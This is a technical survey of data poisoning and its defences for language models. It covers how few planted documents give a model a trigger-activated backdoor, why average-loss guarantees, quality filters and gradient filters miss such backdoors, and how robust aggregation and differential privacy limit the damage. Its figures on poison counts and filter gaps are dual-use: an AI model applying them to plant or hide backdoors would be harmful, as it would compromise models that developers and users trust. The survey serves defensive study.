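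For each poison rate, Halder and colleagues compared the model with a clean one of the same size and training length. The relative increase in perplexity on clean text, Δ, approximately followed a power law:

Δ ≈ Cε^a

The exponent a determines how much a developer gains by removing poison. Suppose 10 percent poison raises perplexity by 5 percent. The next table shows, for three illustrative exponents, the increase that remains after the developer removes 99 percent of the poison.

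| Exponent a | Increase at ε = 10% | Increase at ε = 0.1% |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 5% | 0.5% |
| 1 | 5% | 0.05% |
| 1.5 | 5% | 0.005% |

Halder and colleagues plot the fitted exponents but don't list their values. The exponent is close to 1 early in training, then falls in the smaller models and rises above 1 in the larger ones. None of these results matches the exponent of 2 that their theory gives for a smooth problem.

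At the end of each model's planned training, both the exponent a and the constant C were higher for larger models. A higher C means more damage at high poison rates, but a higher exponent means the damage shrinks faster as the rate falls. If the fits held over a wide enough range, heavy poisoning would damage larger models more than smaller ones, while light poisoning would damage them less. The largest model trained on 39.9 billion tokens, twice what the paper's formula prescribes for its size. Since the exponent changes during training, some of the apparent effect of size may come from this extra training.

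The results of Ru and colleagues roughly agree with these. Raising the noise from 5 to 20 percent increased the extra loss about fivefold, which corresponds to an exponent of 1.2. Their figures are rounded, so the true exponent could be noticeably higher or lower.

The power law may not hold at very low poison rates. Halder and colleagues deliberately used higher rates than backdoor studies do, and they expect the exponent to change when poison is scarce relative to model size. They also measured only performance on clean text, not whether the repeated character changed the model's replies.

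### How much a robust loss could gain

None of the three studies trained a model with a trimmed or redescending loss, so they can't show whether one would beat NLL in pretraining, but they do give some idea of the possible gain. In Ru and colleagues' main test, even a perfect defense against 5 percent random noise could lower the clean loss by only about 0.2 percent. A real defense would also discard some useful text. The experiment in *The Role of Quantization in Loss Spikes*, where ignoring 0.2 percent of tokens already did harm, suggests that the harm from discarding useful text could easily exceed the benefit.

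A robust loss could help more where noise makes training runs diverge, because a failed run can waste a great deal of compute. But in Zhang and colleagues' tests, QK-layernorm prevented this divergence without discounting any data, so a robust loss would have to improve on a network that already uses QK-layernorm.

Heavy poisoning like that in Halder and colleagues' experiments leaves the most room for improvement, and the two kinds of planted reply, random bytes and French text, would make a useful test. Random bytes remain hard to predict, so a trimmed loss could probably keep excluding them. French becomes predictable once a model has learned some of it, and a loss that discounted it early in training would also discount genuine French pages in a mostly English collection.

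## Language-model tests with planted documents

A few hundred planted documents can give a language model a backdoor, and the number needed hardly grows with the size of the corpus. Proven limits on a model's average error do not rule out such a backdoor. Filters that examine each example's gradient have caught nearly all the planted examples in small fine-tuning data sets, but planted documents can be far rarer in a pretraining corpus and may be much harder to distinguish from ordinary ones there.

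### A near-constant number of documents

In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-Constant Number of Poison Samples* (2025), Souly, Rando and colleagues trained 72 language models from scratch, mixing 100, 250 or 500 planted documents into the data for each. The models had 600 million to 13 billion parameters and trained on 6 to 260 billion tokens. The planted documents were meant to create a backdoor that made a model write gibberish after a trigger phrase. They counted the backdoor as working if the trigger raised the perplexity of the model's output by more than 50.

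The backdoor failed with 100 planted documents, but 250 were enough for it to work at every model size and raise perplexity by more than 200.

The planted documents averaged 1,680 tokens, so 250 of them contained 420,000 tokens. That is 0.0035 percent of the 12 billion tokens in a standard run of the smallest model and 0.00016 percent of the 260 billion tokens in one of the largest. The contamination fraction ε was 22 times lower for the largest model, yet the backdoor worked about as well as in the smallest.

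Extra clean data does little to dilute a backdoor because none of it contains the trigger. Whether the backdoor takes hold seems to depend on how often training pushes the model toward the planted response. Souly and colleagues found the same pattern when they continued the training of Pythia, an open model with 6.9 billion parameters, and planted a backdoor that switched its output from English to German. Across shares from 0.1 to 5 percent, the number of planted examples mattered more than their share. The model needed more planted examples when many of them fell in the same batch, perhaps because it then took fewer separate training steps on them.

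In fine-tuning, too, the number of planted examples matters more than their share of the data. When Souly and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, raising the number of clean examples from 1,000 to 100,000 made little difference to the backdoor. *SilentCall* (2026) describes 161 fine-tuning runs on Qwen3-4B with a different planted behavior. No model trained on fewer than 750 planted examples acquired the backdoor, whatever their share of the data, and backdoors became common from about 1,000 examples. The number needed therefore depends on the behavior and the training setup, and 250 is not a universal threshold.

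Clean data can dilute an attack that has no trigger. In *Phantom Transfer*, Draganov, Dur and colleagues (2026) used fine-tuning data to give models a hidden liking for a person, country or religion. The attack's success depended on the proportion of planted examples rather than their number. Two filters from robust statistics failed to stop it, but they were tested on data sets made up entirely of planted examples, so they had no clean majority to compare those examples with.

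Seddik and Seddik (2026), in *Why Backdooring Neural Networks is so Easy?*, offer a partial explanation for the near-constant number of planted documents. They exactly solve a model with a single neuron that separates two classes, and calculate how strong a trigger must be for a given planted share. As the share falls, the required strength grows as one over the square root of the share if the neuron's features are fixed, but only as one over the fourth root if the neuron can learn a feature that detects the trigger. When the share falls 22-fold, the trigger must become 4.7 times as strong in the first case and 2.2 times as strong in the second. The explanation is only partial because Souly and colleagues did not strengthen their trigger for larger corpora.

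Developers normally train a model further after pretraining, which may remove a backdoor. It removed the pretraining backdoors that Souly and colleagues planted. But in October 2026, Hu, Hu and colleagues reported in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* that their backdoors survived clean fine-tuning, preference training and reinforcement learning. With one type of trigger, their 4-billion-parameter model showed the planted behavior at least once in 32 attempts on 92.7 percent of test prompts. This took about 500,000 planted documents, or 0.1 percent of the corpus.

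The evidence on model size is mixed. In those experiments, survival rose with size from 0.6 to 4 billion parameters. In *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026) planted a preference for one company over another and found that survival fell with size. After clean fine-tuning, a 65-million-parameter model kept about 40 percent of the effect, while a 709-million-parameter model kept under 15 percent.

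### Why guarantees on average error miss backdoors

Most of the proofs for robust training limit a model's average loss on clean data, or its distance from the best model for those data. Suppose a trigger occurs in a share q of ordinary text, and the loss on any text is at most L. A backdoored model can match a clean model on all other text. However badly it behaves after the trigger, its average loss can then exceed the clean model's by no more than

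qL

NLL has no upper limit, but if a model gives every token a probability of at least one in a billion, its loss per token is at most 20.7. If the trigger occurs in one billionth of ordinary text, the backdoor adds at most 0.00000002 to the average loss, half a million times less than the 0.01 that garbled text added to the loss of Ru and colleagues' larger model.

The guarantees are much too loose to exclude such a small difference. If each document has 1,000 tokens, 250 planted documents among 260 billion tokens make ε about one in a million. Gao and colleagues' bound for convex losses allows an excess loss of order √ε, which is 0.001 with all constants set to 1. That is about 50,000 times the excess loss the backdoor requires. If the trigger never occurs in ordinary text, q is zero and the backdoored model has the same average loss on clean text as the clean model, so no bound on that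 loss could rule out the backdoor.

A small ε therefore offers little protection against backdoors. It limits how far average performance can fall, but someone planting a backdoor wants to preserve average performance anyway. In the neuron that Seddik and Seddik study, clean accuracy changes only with the square of the planted share, so planting 1 percent changes it by an amount on the order of 0.0001.

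Tests on full models gave similar results. Souly and colleagues compared a backdoored Pythia with the original on eight standard benchmarks. The backdoored model scored between 1.0 percentage points lower and 0.6 points higher, and most differences were 0.3 points or less. Hu and colleagues' poisoned base models also scored within one point of the clean ones on average. A developer who watches only the validation loss and benchmark scores would have no reason to suspect a backdoor. A guarantee that excludes backdoors would have to cover individual inputs, including inputs that clean text never contains.

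### What it would cost to trim planted documents

A trimmed loss could remove planted documents directly if they are among those the model fits worst. At 1,000 tokens per document, a corpus of 260 billion tokens has 260 million documents. Dropping the 0.1 percent with the highest loss removes 260,000. If all 250 planted documents are in that group, the developer loses about a thousand clean documents for each planted one.

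Trimming 0.1 percent of the corpus removes little text, though the removed documents are not a random sample. A more immediate problem is that the planted documents' loss may not be high enough for trimming to remove them. Planted gibberish is the easiest case because its loss stays high, but garbled pages already on the web can have high loss too. If 1 percent of the corpus is garbled and equally unpredictable, the 260,000 trimmed documents would come from a pool of 2.6 million and include only about 25 of the 250 planted ones. To leave only 100 planted documents, the number at which the attack failed in the tests by Souly and colleagues, the developer would have to drop 0.6 percent of the corpus, or nearly 1.6 million documents.

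Planted text that the model can learn to predict, such as German after a trigger, may end up with a low loss. *Two Sides of the Same Coin* (2026) found that most of the examples with the lowest loss after training were planted. Trimming removes high-loss examples, so it would keep these.

In *Winter Soldier*, Bouaziz, Videau and colleagues (2026) taught language models secret responses that appear nowhere in the training data, so a filter that searched for the secret prompt and response together would find nothing. They planted less than 0.005 percent of the tokens, and the models' benchmark performance did not drop.

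Because an attack's success depends on the number of planted documents left in the data, a filter must catch a larger share when more are planted. Suppose again that 100 planted documents can get past the filter without harm. The filter must then catch 60 percent of 250 planted documents, 96 percent of 2,500, and 99.6 percent of 25,000. Hu and colleagues likewise conclude that filters would need near-perfect recall, meaning they would have to find almost every planted document.

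The quality filters that developers already use offer almost no specific protection against planted text. Graf and colleagues simulated web pages with planted comments and passed the extracted text through a standard set of pretraining filters. The filters kept 5.5 percent of the pages with planted comments and 7.2 percent of those with ordinary comments. They removed most pages of both kinds, at similar rates.

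A developer could also keep all the data and change the loss. Wu, Cheng and colleagues (2024) tested one such defense, DeCE, which modifies cross-entropy, in *Gracefully Filtering Backdoor Samples for Generative Large Language Models without Retraining*. They fine-tuned Llama-2-7B on four question-answering data sets, with three kinds of trigger and 10 percent of the examples planted. In nine of the 12 combinations of data set and trigger, the model trained with DeCE still gave the planted response to more than 79 percent of questions with the trigger. Accuracy on ordinary questions fell by at most about 3 points. One would expect roughly this result if discounting unlikely tokens delays the learning of a backdoor but doesn't prevent it.

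### Filters that examine each example's gradient

Wu and colleagues had better results with a filter of their own, GraCeFul, which drops suspicious examples before fine-tuning:

1. Compute the gradient of each example's loss with respect to the model's output layer.
2. Apply the discrete cosine transform, a technique from image compression, and keep the 1/64 of the result that describes the broadest patterns in the gradient.
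3. Compress what remains to 32 numbers per example.
4. Sort the examples into two clusters and drop the smaller one.

GraCeFul found 87 to 100 percent of the planted examples on Llama-2-7B, and the fine-tuned models never gave the planted response. Wu and colleagues also tested the method on Vicuna-7B.

Dropping the smaller cluster assumes that the data contain planted examples and that these are in the minority. Zhao, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *GradSentry*, avoid this by scoring each example separately. Their filter, also called GradSentry, takes a portion of the same output-layer gradient and computes its 16 largest singular values, which measure how strongly the gradient acts in 16 independent directions. It divides each value by their total to get shares p₁ to p₁₆, and calculates

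score = −(Σ pⱼ log pⱼ) / log 16

The score is 0 if one direction has all the strength and 1 if all 16 are equally strong. If one direction has 90 percent and the others share the rest equally, the score is 0.21; if it has half, the score is 0.74. Zhao and colleagues found that planted examples have higher scores than clean ones. They suggest that the model has to learn both the normal task and the response to the trigger from a planted example, which spreads the gradient over more directions.

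If the distribution of scores has two clear peaks, GradSentry puts the cutoff at the lowest point between them. Otherwise, it uses a cutoff of 0.7.

Zhao and colleagues compared the filters on Llama-2-7B with the same four data sets, four attacks, and 10 percent planted examples. They included CUBE, an older method that clusters the model's internal representations of the examples. They also ran each filter on data with nothing planted, so every example a filter dropped was a false positive.

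| Filter | Planted examples found | Clean examples kept when nothing is planted, average | Same, worst data set |
|---|---|---|---|
| GradSentry | 100% | 97.2% | 89.4% |
| GraCeFul | 88.5% to 100% | 79.4% | 52.5% |
| CUBE | 98.2% to 100% | 73.4% | 56.8% |

GraCeFul always forms two clusters, so it drops one even when all the data are clean. On WebQA, a data set of 3,401 questions, this removed nearly half the examples.

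GradSentry and GraCeFul are closer in performance when 10 percent of the examples are planted. On WebQA, GradSentry found all 340 planted examples but, judging from its reported accuracy scores, also dropped 8 to 10 percent of the clean ones. GraCeFul dropped no clean examples there but missed 35 to 39 planted ones. These were too few to create a working backdoor, which fits the finding that an attack needs a minimum number of planted examples. On the other three data sets, GradSentry dropped less than 1 percent of the clean examples.

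GradSentry also found every planted example when Zhao and colleagues varied the planted share from 1 to 90 percent. GraCeFul's rule fails when more than half the examples are planted, because the clean examples then form the smaller cluster.

The tests against informed attackers were limited. Wu and colleagues used three standard attacks, none of them designed to evade GraCeFul. Zhao and colleagues tested one attacker who knew how GradSentry worked and added ordinary material to the planted examples to make their gradients look normal. GradSentry still found all the planted examples on all four data sets. But Zhao and colleagues acknowledge that this attack lowered the score only indirectly, and they did not test an attacker who optimized the planted examples against the score. This gap matters because Koh and colleagues broke earlier filters by designing attacks around them.

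### Why fine-tuning results may not carry over to pretraining

Answer length may explain part of GradSentry's success. The gradient of the output layer is a sum of rank-one terms, one per target token. If the loss covers only the answer, as is usual in fine-tuning, a three-token answer gives at most three nonzero singular values and a score of at most 0.40, while a 15-token answer can score up to 0.98. Answers in these data sets tend to be short, and the same extra text lengthened every planted answer. The score could therefore separate long answers from short ones without detecting anything specific to a backdoor. This would also explain the false positives on WebQA if some of its correct answers are long lists.

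In pretraining, nearly every document has hundreds of target tokens, so this difference in length would disappear. Zhao and colleagues say that pretraining needs further study.

Choosing a cutoff would also be harder. The lowest share of planted documents in the GradSentry tests was 1 percent, about 10,000 times the share of 250 documents in 260 million. Those 250 documents would be too few to form a visible second peak, so GradSentry would have to use its fixed cutoff of 0.7. But the best cutoff ranged from about 0.7 to 0.8 across seven models with 6 to 9 billion parameters, so a fixed value could drop many clean documents.

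The false-positive rates on clean question-answering data give a rough idea of how many clean documents the filter would discard. Out of 260 million documents, it would drop 156,000 at the lowest rate, 0.06 percent, and almost 28 million at the highest, 10.6 percent. The gradients of a web corpus are probably more varied than those of a few thousand similar questions, because the corpus mixes languages, computer code, tables and conversation.

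Comparing gradients across documents doesn't solve the problem that planted documents are rare. Sever limits planted gradients to about σ/√ε, where σ is the normal spread of gradients and ε is the fraction of documents that are planted. When one document in a million is planted, this limit is a thousand times the normal spread.

The developer must also choose which model to use for computing the gradients. Fine-tuning starts with a pretrained model that has not been trained on the planted examples, so its loss on the planted response is still high. At the start of pretraining, the model's loss is high on every document, planted or not. By the end, the model may have learned the backdoor, and the planted documents' gradients may have shrunk. An older model could score the corpus instead, but only if its own training data did not contain the same planted documents.

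Computation is less of an obstacle than it used to be. In *Follow the Gradient*, Reddy, Abbas and colleagues (2026) computed compressed gradients for 939,343 fine-tuning examples in about an hour on eight H100 chips, partly by using only the last four blocks of the network. At that speed, 260 million documents of similar length would take under 12 days on the same chips. But the method ranks examples by how closely their gradients match those of known unsafe responses, and the team removed the top-ranked 20 percent. A developer looking for an unknown backdoor has no such responses to compare with, and discarding 52 million documents to remove 250 would hardly be practical.

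## Robust averaging when many machines train one model

Large training runs split each batch among many machines. Each machine computes a gradient on its share of the data, and a server averages the gradients and updates the model. If outsiders own some of the machines, a single one can ruin the average by sending a huge vector. Robust aggregation replaces the mean with a rule that is less sensitive to outliers. The theory assumes that up to b of the n machines may send arbitrary vectors, which covers broken hardware as well as attackers. Robust aggregation helps against bad data only when the data are on a minority of the machines.

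### Five rules and one set of gradients

Most of the research uses some of these five rules:

- The coordinate-wise median takes the median of each coordinate separately.
- The trimmed mean drops the b largest and b smallest values in each coordinate and averages the rest.
- Krum gives each gradient a score, the sum of its squared distances to its n − b − 2 nearest neighbors, and returns the gradient with the lowest score.
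- The geometric median is the point with the smallest total distance to all the gradients.
- Centered clipping starts from a reference point, usually the result of the previous step. It shortens each gradient's difference from that point to a maximum length, then adds the average of the shortened differences to the point.

Suppose five machines send the gradients (1, 2), (2, 1), (2, 3), (7, 2) and (−27, 12), and only the last is bad. The mean of the four honest gradients is (3, 2). Centered clipping in the table uses a reference point of (2, 2) and a maximum length of 2.

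| Rule | Result | Distance from the honest mean |
|---|---|---|
| Mean | (−3, 4) | 6.3 |
| Coordinate-wise median | (2, 2) | 1.0 |
| Trimmed mean | (1.7, 2.3) | 1.4 |
| Krum | (1, 2) | 2.0 |
| Geometric median | (1.5, 2.1) | 1.5 |
| Centered clipping | (1.8, 2.1) | 1.2 |

All five robust rules come much closer than the mean, whose first coordinate has the wrong sign. But all five give a first coordinate that is too low, because they also discount the honest gradient (7, 2). If the fifth machine were honest too and sent (3, 2), the mean would be exactly right, but the median would still be (2, 2).

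### The best any rule can do

The standard measure of robustness is a number κ. Write R for the rule's output, gᵢ for the gradient from machine i and ḡ for the honest mean. A rule has robustness κ if

‖R − ḡ‖² ≤ κ · (the average of ‖gᵢ − ḡ‖² over the honest machines)

whatever the bad machines send and whichever n − b machines are honest. In the example, the average on the right is 6. The squared error of the mean is 40, and it grows without limit as the bad vector gets longer, so no finite κ works for the mean.

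Ruan, Wang and Liu (2026), in *Byzantine-Robust Distributed SGD*, cite an earlier proof that no rule can have κ below

b/(n − 2b)

With 10 bad machines out of 100, this minimum is 10/80, or 0.125, so the squared error can be an eighth of the honest machines' average squared distance from their mean. With 40 bad machines, the minimum is 40/20, or 2, so the squared error can be twice that average.

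The minimum follows from the same ambiguity as in the tennis example, with 90 machines sending 0 and ten sending 1. If the ten are bad, the rule has to return 0, because every honest machine sent 0. If the ten are honest and the bad machines are among those sending 0, the honest mean is 1/9 and the honest machines' average squared distance from it is 8/81. Returning 0 then gives a squared error of 1/81, which is an eighth of that average.

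Proven upper bounds on κ for actual rules can be much higher than the minimum. In *GISKARD*, Touat, Sabater and colleagues (2026) analyze a coordinate-wise median that the machines find by binary search. They prove that, apart from rounding, its κ is at most 2.25 when 10 of 100 machines are bad, and at most 6 when 40 are.

### Why honest differences leave an error

More training doesn't remove this error. At the best model, the honest gradients average to zero, but the individual gradients are not zero. In the example, subtracting the honest mean from the first coordinates leaves −2, −1, −1 and +4 for the honest machines. Their average is zero, so the model should stay where it is, but the median with the bad machine included is −1, which moves the model away from its best setting.

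Ruan and colleagues prove that the average squared length of the honest gradient can stay as high as order

κG²/(1 − κB²)

G and B measure how much honest machines disagree, as in the bound of Allouah and colleagues. With the lowest possible κ, the two formulas depend on the share of bad machines in the same way, so if B² is 2, the guarantee again fails when 25 percent of the machines are bad.

Random differences between batches add a similar term. Each machine can remove most of it by sending a running average of its recent gradients, known as momentum. Momentum can't remove the effect of lasting differences between the machines' data sets.

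Touat and colleagues tested how much these differences matter with 100 machines, including 25 attackers that could see every honest gradient. On handwritten digits, their median reached 97 percent accuracy when the machines held similar data, but only 18 percent when about half of the machines drew at least three quarters of their examples from a single digit. A filter based on the directions in which gradients vary most still reached 97 percent. But on CIFAR-10, that filter's accuracy fell from 70 to 29 percent.

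### When the plain mean does better

Wrong labels do less harm than arbitrary gradients. In a one-layer classifier, for instance, the norm of an example's gradient is at most twice the norm of its input, whatever the label. Peng and colleagues work out when the plain mean handles wrong labels better than the robust rules do.

Let A be the greatest distance between the gradient of a machine with mislabeled data and the honest mean, and let ξ be the greatest such distance for an honest machine. If b of n machines have mislabeled data, they move the plain mean by at most (b/n)A. The error of a robust rule depends on ξ, because the rule may discard honest machines that differ from the rest. The mean therefore does better when A is not much larger than ξ. Peng and colleagues show that this condition holds for the one-layer classifier if each honest machine holds a single class that no other honest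 machine has, and inputs are of similar size across machines.

The next table gives their bounds on the squared gradient remaining after long training, in units of ξ², with A equal to ξ and constants ignored. The FABA rule repeatedly drops the gradient furthest from the current mean.

| Rule | Formula | 10 bad of 100 | 30 bad of 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | (b/n)² | 0.01 | 0.09 |
| Trimmed mean | b²/(n − 2b)² | 0.016 | 0.56 |
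| FABA | b²/(n − 3b)² | 0.02 | 9 |

No rule that treats all machines alike can improve on the mean's bound here by more than a constant factor. The bound for centered clipping is b/n, where b is the number of bad machines, so with 10 bad machines it is ten times the mean's. The trimmed mean may do worse than its formula suggests, because the full proof contains an extra factor that can be as large as the number of honest machines.

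Peng and colleagues trained a small network on handwritten digits using ten machines, one of which relabeled each digit k as 9 − k. They varied how unevenly the digits were spread across the machines. They also tested LFighter, which sorts the gradients into clusters and drops the smaller, denser cluster. The table shows test accuracy in percent.

| Spread of digits | Labels flipped on the bad machine | Mean | Trimmed mean | Centered clipping | FABA | LFighter |
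|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fairly even | None | 94.4 | 94.3 | 93.9 | 94.1 | 94.2 |
| | All | 94.2 | 93.7 | 93.8 | 94.2 | 94.4 |
| Uneven | None | 94.1 | 91.3 | 92.5 | 94.0 | 91.7 |
| | All | 83.3 | 80.5 | 83.1 | 94.3 | 94.5 |
| Very uneven | None | 94.6 | 80.1 | 91.6 | 86.8 | 86.8 |
| | All | 85.1 | 72.6 | 82.8 | 77.3 | 81.6 |

When data was spread very unevenly across machines, the mean was the most accurate rule, and the trimmed mean lost 14 points even when every label was correct. But when the spread was less uneven and all labels were flipped, FABA and LFighter beat the mean by 11 points, so the mean isn't a safe default against wrong labels.

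Even where the mean did best, the flipped labels lowered its accuracy by 9.5 points, about as much as getting one of the ten digits entirely wrong would. The bad machine probably held nearly all the examples of some digit, and no averaging rule can teach the model a digit that is missing from the honest machines' data.

The theorem is less reassuring for planted text, where the attacker also controls the inputs and the limit on A may be much looser.

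### The cost of a stronger rule

The guarantees for the median and the trimmed mean weaken as models grow, because small errors in each coordinate add up. With d parameters, the worst-case error is of order √d times the standard deviation of honest gradients in the direction where they vary most. Filters that look for this direction, as Sever does, avoid the factor √d, but the earlier ones needed at least n·d² operations per step. For a model with 134 million parameters, d² is about 18 quadrillion.

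Lee, Kolluri and colleagues (2025) reduced this to roughly n·d operations in *A Practical and Secure Byzantine Robust Aggregator*. Their method, RandEigen, repeatedly drops gradients that lie far out in the direction of greatest variation, as Sever does. To find that direction with little computation, it first randomly projects each gradient onto far fewer dimensions (around 2,000 for a model of that size), which roughly preserves the distances between gradients.

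RandEigen filters gradients until the largest variance stops changing, then averages the original gradients that remain. Earlier filters stop when the variance falls below a threshold, which the developer has to estimate from clean data. An attacker who knows the threshold can keep the variance just below it.

The proof holds when at most one machine in 12 is bad. At that limit, the bound on the expected error is 116 times the honest spread. That is still about a hundred times tighter than a bound of √d times the spread, where d is the number of parameters, for a model with 134 million parameters. The bound gets looser as the share of bad machines falls, which must be a weakness of the proof, since fewer bad machines can't do more harm.

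In the largest test, 20 machines, four of them malicious, fine-tuned BERT to classify the sentiment of movie reviews. BERT is a language model from 2018 with about 134 million parameters by the paper's count. The HiDRA attack is designed to defeat the earlier filters, and the backdoor attack alters the model's internal representation of a trigger word.

| Test | Mean | Earlier filter | RandEigen |
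|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy, no attack | 94.5% | 92.9% | 92.5% |
| Accuracy, HiDRA | 44.8% | 43.7% | 92.7% |
| Backdoor success rate | 100% | 9.1% | 6.6% |
| Seconds per averaging step | 0.01 | 35 to 38 | 1.6 to 1.8 |

These times are weak evidence of how long averaging would take for much larger models. RandEigen took longer, 2.1 to 2.8 seconds, to average gradients from 100 machines for image networks with about 1/500 as many parameters. Something other than the number of parameters evidently accounted for much of the running time.

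A filter like RandEigen also uses more memory than a mean, because it needs each machine's gradient separately. To compute a mean, machines can add up gradients as they pass them along. At two bytes per parameter, 100 separate gradients for a model with 70 billion parameters take up 14 terabytes.

RandEigen also relies on an honest server. Touat and colleagues avoid this by having small committees of participants count, under encryption-like protection, how many values lie below each trial median. With 10 percent of participants malicious, the busiest participant sends and receives up to 392 gigabytes when there are 1,000 participants and 2 terabytes when there are a million. At a million participants, nearly 90 percent of this traffic comes from generating random noise for privacy. These figures are for finding the median of a single parameter, and the traffic grows in proportion to the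 number of parameters, so the method requires far too much communication for training a language model.

### Language models split across untrusted machines

The averaging rules assume that every machine computes a gradient for the whole model. Volunteers' machines are often too small for this, so decentralized projects also split the model by layers. One machine computes the first few layers and passes its outputs, called activations, to the next. The machines then pass gradients with respect to those activations back in reverse order. A malicious machine can corrupt the activations or the gradients it sends, and the machines further along then work from corrupted inputs.

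*SENTINEL* (Dolatabadi, Ajanthan and colleagues, 2026) places trusted verifiers between the stages. Each verifier keeps a running average of the signals at its stage and measures how far each new signal is from it. It flags a machine whose distance is unusual compared with the recent median and interquartile range, a test that Tukey proposed in the 1970s. A machine that is flagged repeatedly is banned. The verifiers first need about 1,000 training steps with only honest machines, and more than half of the machines at every stage must be honest.

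Dolatabadi and colleagues trained a model with 600 million parameters on 128 machines, a quarter of them malicious. Without an attack, the final loss was 3.82. Noise designed to resemble normal activations raised the loss to 7.68 without verification, but only to 3.83 with it. The verifiers never caught machines that flipped the signs of some gradient values at random. This attack raised the loss to as much as 3.99. The researchers regard this damage as limited, although it makes perplexity about 19 percent higher than without an attack.

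The largest model had 4 billion parameters and trained on 176 machines. The verifiers caught 69 percent of the attackers, and the final loss was 3.71, compared with 3.67 without an attack. Verification takes little compute because it repeats none of the training computation. An earlier scheme that did all the work twice caught every attacker but halved the training speed, from about 13,000 to 6,500 tokens per second.

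Verification can work alongside robust averaging. With verification in place, the 600-million-parameter model had a loss of 3.87 under mixed attacks when it combined gradients with Krum, and 3.83 when it used the plain mean. The attackers in this test corrupted the signals between stages, not the averaging itself, so the result shows how much Krum raises the loss but doesn't measure how well it protects the averaging. Dolatabadi and colleagues also leave backdoors out of scope. Verification would not catch a machine that correctly processes a planted document, because the signals it sends are correct.

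### Inside a single laboratory

A laboratory that trains on its own machines can use robust averaging against faulty hardware, but the method does much less against planted text. Developers normally shuffle the data before dividing it among machines, so every machine receives some planted text. Suppose 10 percent of the documents are planted, and the average gradient in some direction is 1 for clean documents and −9 for planted ones. If each machine processes 1,000 documents per step, it usually receives between 80 and 120 planted ones, and its average gradient is close to zero. No machine sends a value near the correct 1, so all n machines count as bad in the theory, and the mean, the median and Krum all return roughly zero.

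Robust averaging is less suited to very rare poison. If 250 documents out of 260 million are planted and each step uses 4,000 documents, only about one step in 260 includes a planted document, and it sits on a single machine. A median would limit that machine's influence, but it would do the same to any machine with an unusual but correct document. Averaging with the clean documents on the same machine has also already removed much of what makes the planted document distinctive.

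The laboratory could stop shuffling and give each machine the text from one source, so that a malicious source would stand out. The honest machines would then differ much more from each other, since one might hold only computer code and another only French. The trimmed mean lost 14 points under these conditions, even with no bad data.

The rule can also apply to individual examples instead of machines. Lee and colleagues tried this on handwritten digits with two attacks that planted fewer than 5 percent of the examples. RandEigen reduced one attack's success rate from 87 to 4 percent and the other's from 93 to 3 percent, and accuracy fell by less than one point. It worked because the planted examples' gradients were clear outliers, and Lee and colleagues acknowledge that an attack that shifts each update only slightly might still succeed. The method also needs much more memory for a language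 model. With a billion parameters at two bytes each, separate gradients for a batch of 4,000 documents would take 8 terabytes.

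## Models trained with a proven cap on each example's influence

Differentially private training clips each example's gradient and adds random noise to put a proven limit on how much one training example can change a model's behavior. Google has pretrained a billion-parameter language model this way. The limit covers backdoors as well as average accuracy, but it guarantees nothing once an attacker plants about a dozen sequences, and the noise makes facts much harder to learn. Another method trains many models on separate parts of the data and combines their outputs by vote. It can withstand hundreds of planted fine-tuning examples, but it takes a lot of compute.

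### Clipping, noise and accounting

Differential privacy began as a way to protect people whose records are in a data set. McKenna, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws for Differentially Private Language Models*, describe the usual training method, which repeats five steps:

1. Draw a random batch, in which every example has the same small chance of appearing.
2. Clip each example's gradient separately.
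3. Average the clipped gradients.
4. Add random noise from a normal distribution to every coordinate of the average.
5. Pass the noisy average to an ordinary optimizer such as Adam, which updates the parameters.

A separate calculation, called privacy accounting, gives the total effect one example can have over the whole run. This total depends on the amount of noise, the batch size, the number of steps and the size of the data set. Developers usually choose the total first and then compute how much noise they need.

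Clipping alone limits how far an example can move the model in one step, but it guarantees little about the finished model. Suppose that, without noise, one planted example changes a parameter from 0.50000 to 0.50001. The probability that the parameter exceeds 0.500005 then jumps from 0 to 1, and later steps may magnify the difference. With enough noise, the parameter could fall above or below 0.500005 with or without the planted example, so the example can only change the probability of each outcome.

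The formal guarantee compares two data sets, D and D′, that differ in one example. For every set of possible models M,

P(training on D gives a model in M) ≤ e^(ε_DP) · P(training on D′ gives a model in M) + δ

Here ε_DP is the privacy budget, and a smaller budget is stricter. The constant δ, often called the failure probability, is a tiny allowance for cases where the bound from the first term doesn't hold.

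M can be any set of models, such as all those that write gibberish after a particular phrase. The guarantee therefore directly limits the probability of getting a backdoored model, unlike a guarantee on average loss.

### What the budget promises against planted examples

Ma, Zhu and Hsu (2019), in *Data Poisoning against Differentially-Private Learners*, turned the privacy guarantee into a limit on poisoning. Their proof changes the data one example at a time and applies the guarantee at each change. Every change can multiply an outcome's probability by e^(ε_DP), so k changes can multiply it by e^(k·ε_DP). In effect, the budget grows k-fold. The failure probability also builds up along the way. If an outcome has probability p₀ with clean data, its probability after k changes is at most

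e^(k·ε_DP) · p₀ + δ(e^(k·ε_DP) − 1)/(e^(ε_DP) − 1)

The table applies the formula to Google's model, which has a budget of 2 and a failure probability of 1.1 in 10 billion. The third column covers an outcome that has a one-in-a-million chance with clean data, and the last column covers one that clean data could never produce.

| Planted sequences | Factor | Highest probability, from 1 in a million | Highest probability, from zero |
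|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 7.4 | 1 in 135,000 | 1 in 9 billion |
| 5 | 22,000 | 2.2% | 1 in 2.6 million |
| 7 | 1.2 million | no limit | 1 in 48,000 |
| 12 | 26 billion | no limit | 46% |
| 13 | 196 billion | no limit | no limit |
| 250 | e^500 | no limit | no limit |

One planted sequence can do very little. In pretraining tests by Souly and colleagues, however, 250 documents were enough to create a backdoor. For 250 planted sequences, the factor rises to e^500, a number with 218 digits, which provides no protection. Keeping the factor at 7.4 against that many sequences would require a privacy budget of 0.008.

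If the failure probability were zero, an outcome that clean data could never produce would stay impossible no matter how many sequences an attacker planted, but with a positive failure probability even this protection ends, in this case at 13 planted sequences.

The bound describes the worst case, so real attacks may do less damage. Ma and colleagues attacked small private models, assuming an attacker with full knowledge of the data and the training method but not of the random noise. The attacks worked once the attacker could alter enough examples, but they did much less damage than the theorem's upper limit.

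The guarantee also depends on what counts as one example, which for Google's model is a sequence of 1,024 tokens rather than a document. The documents planted by Souly and colleagues were longer than that on average, so a typical one would take up at least two sequences. Google's data mixture could also include the same document up to seven times, and the guarantee treats each copy as a separate example. Seven copies would take up at least 14 sequences, so in the worst case a single planted document could exhaust the guarantee. Most of Google's sources repeated documents fewer than three times, so the guarantee could cover a few planted documents, but nowhere near 250.

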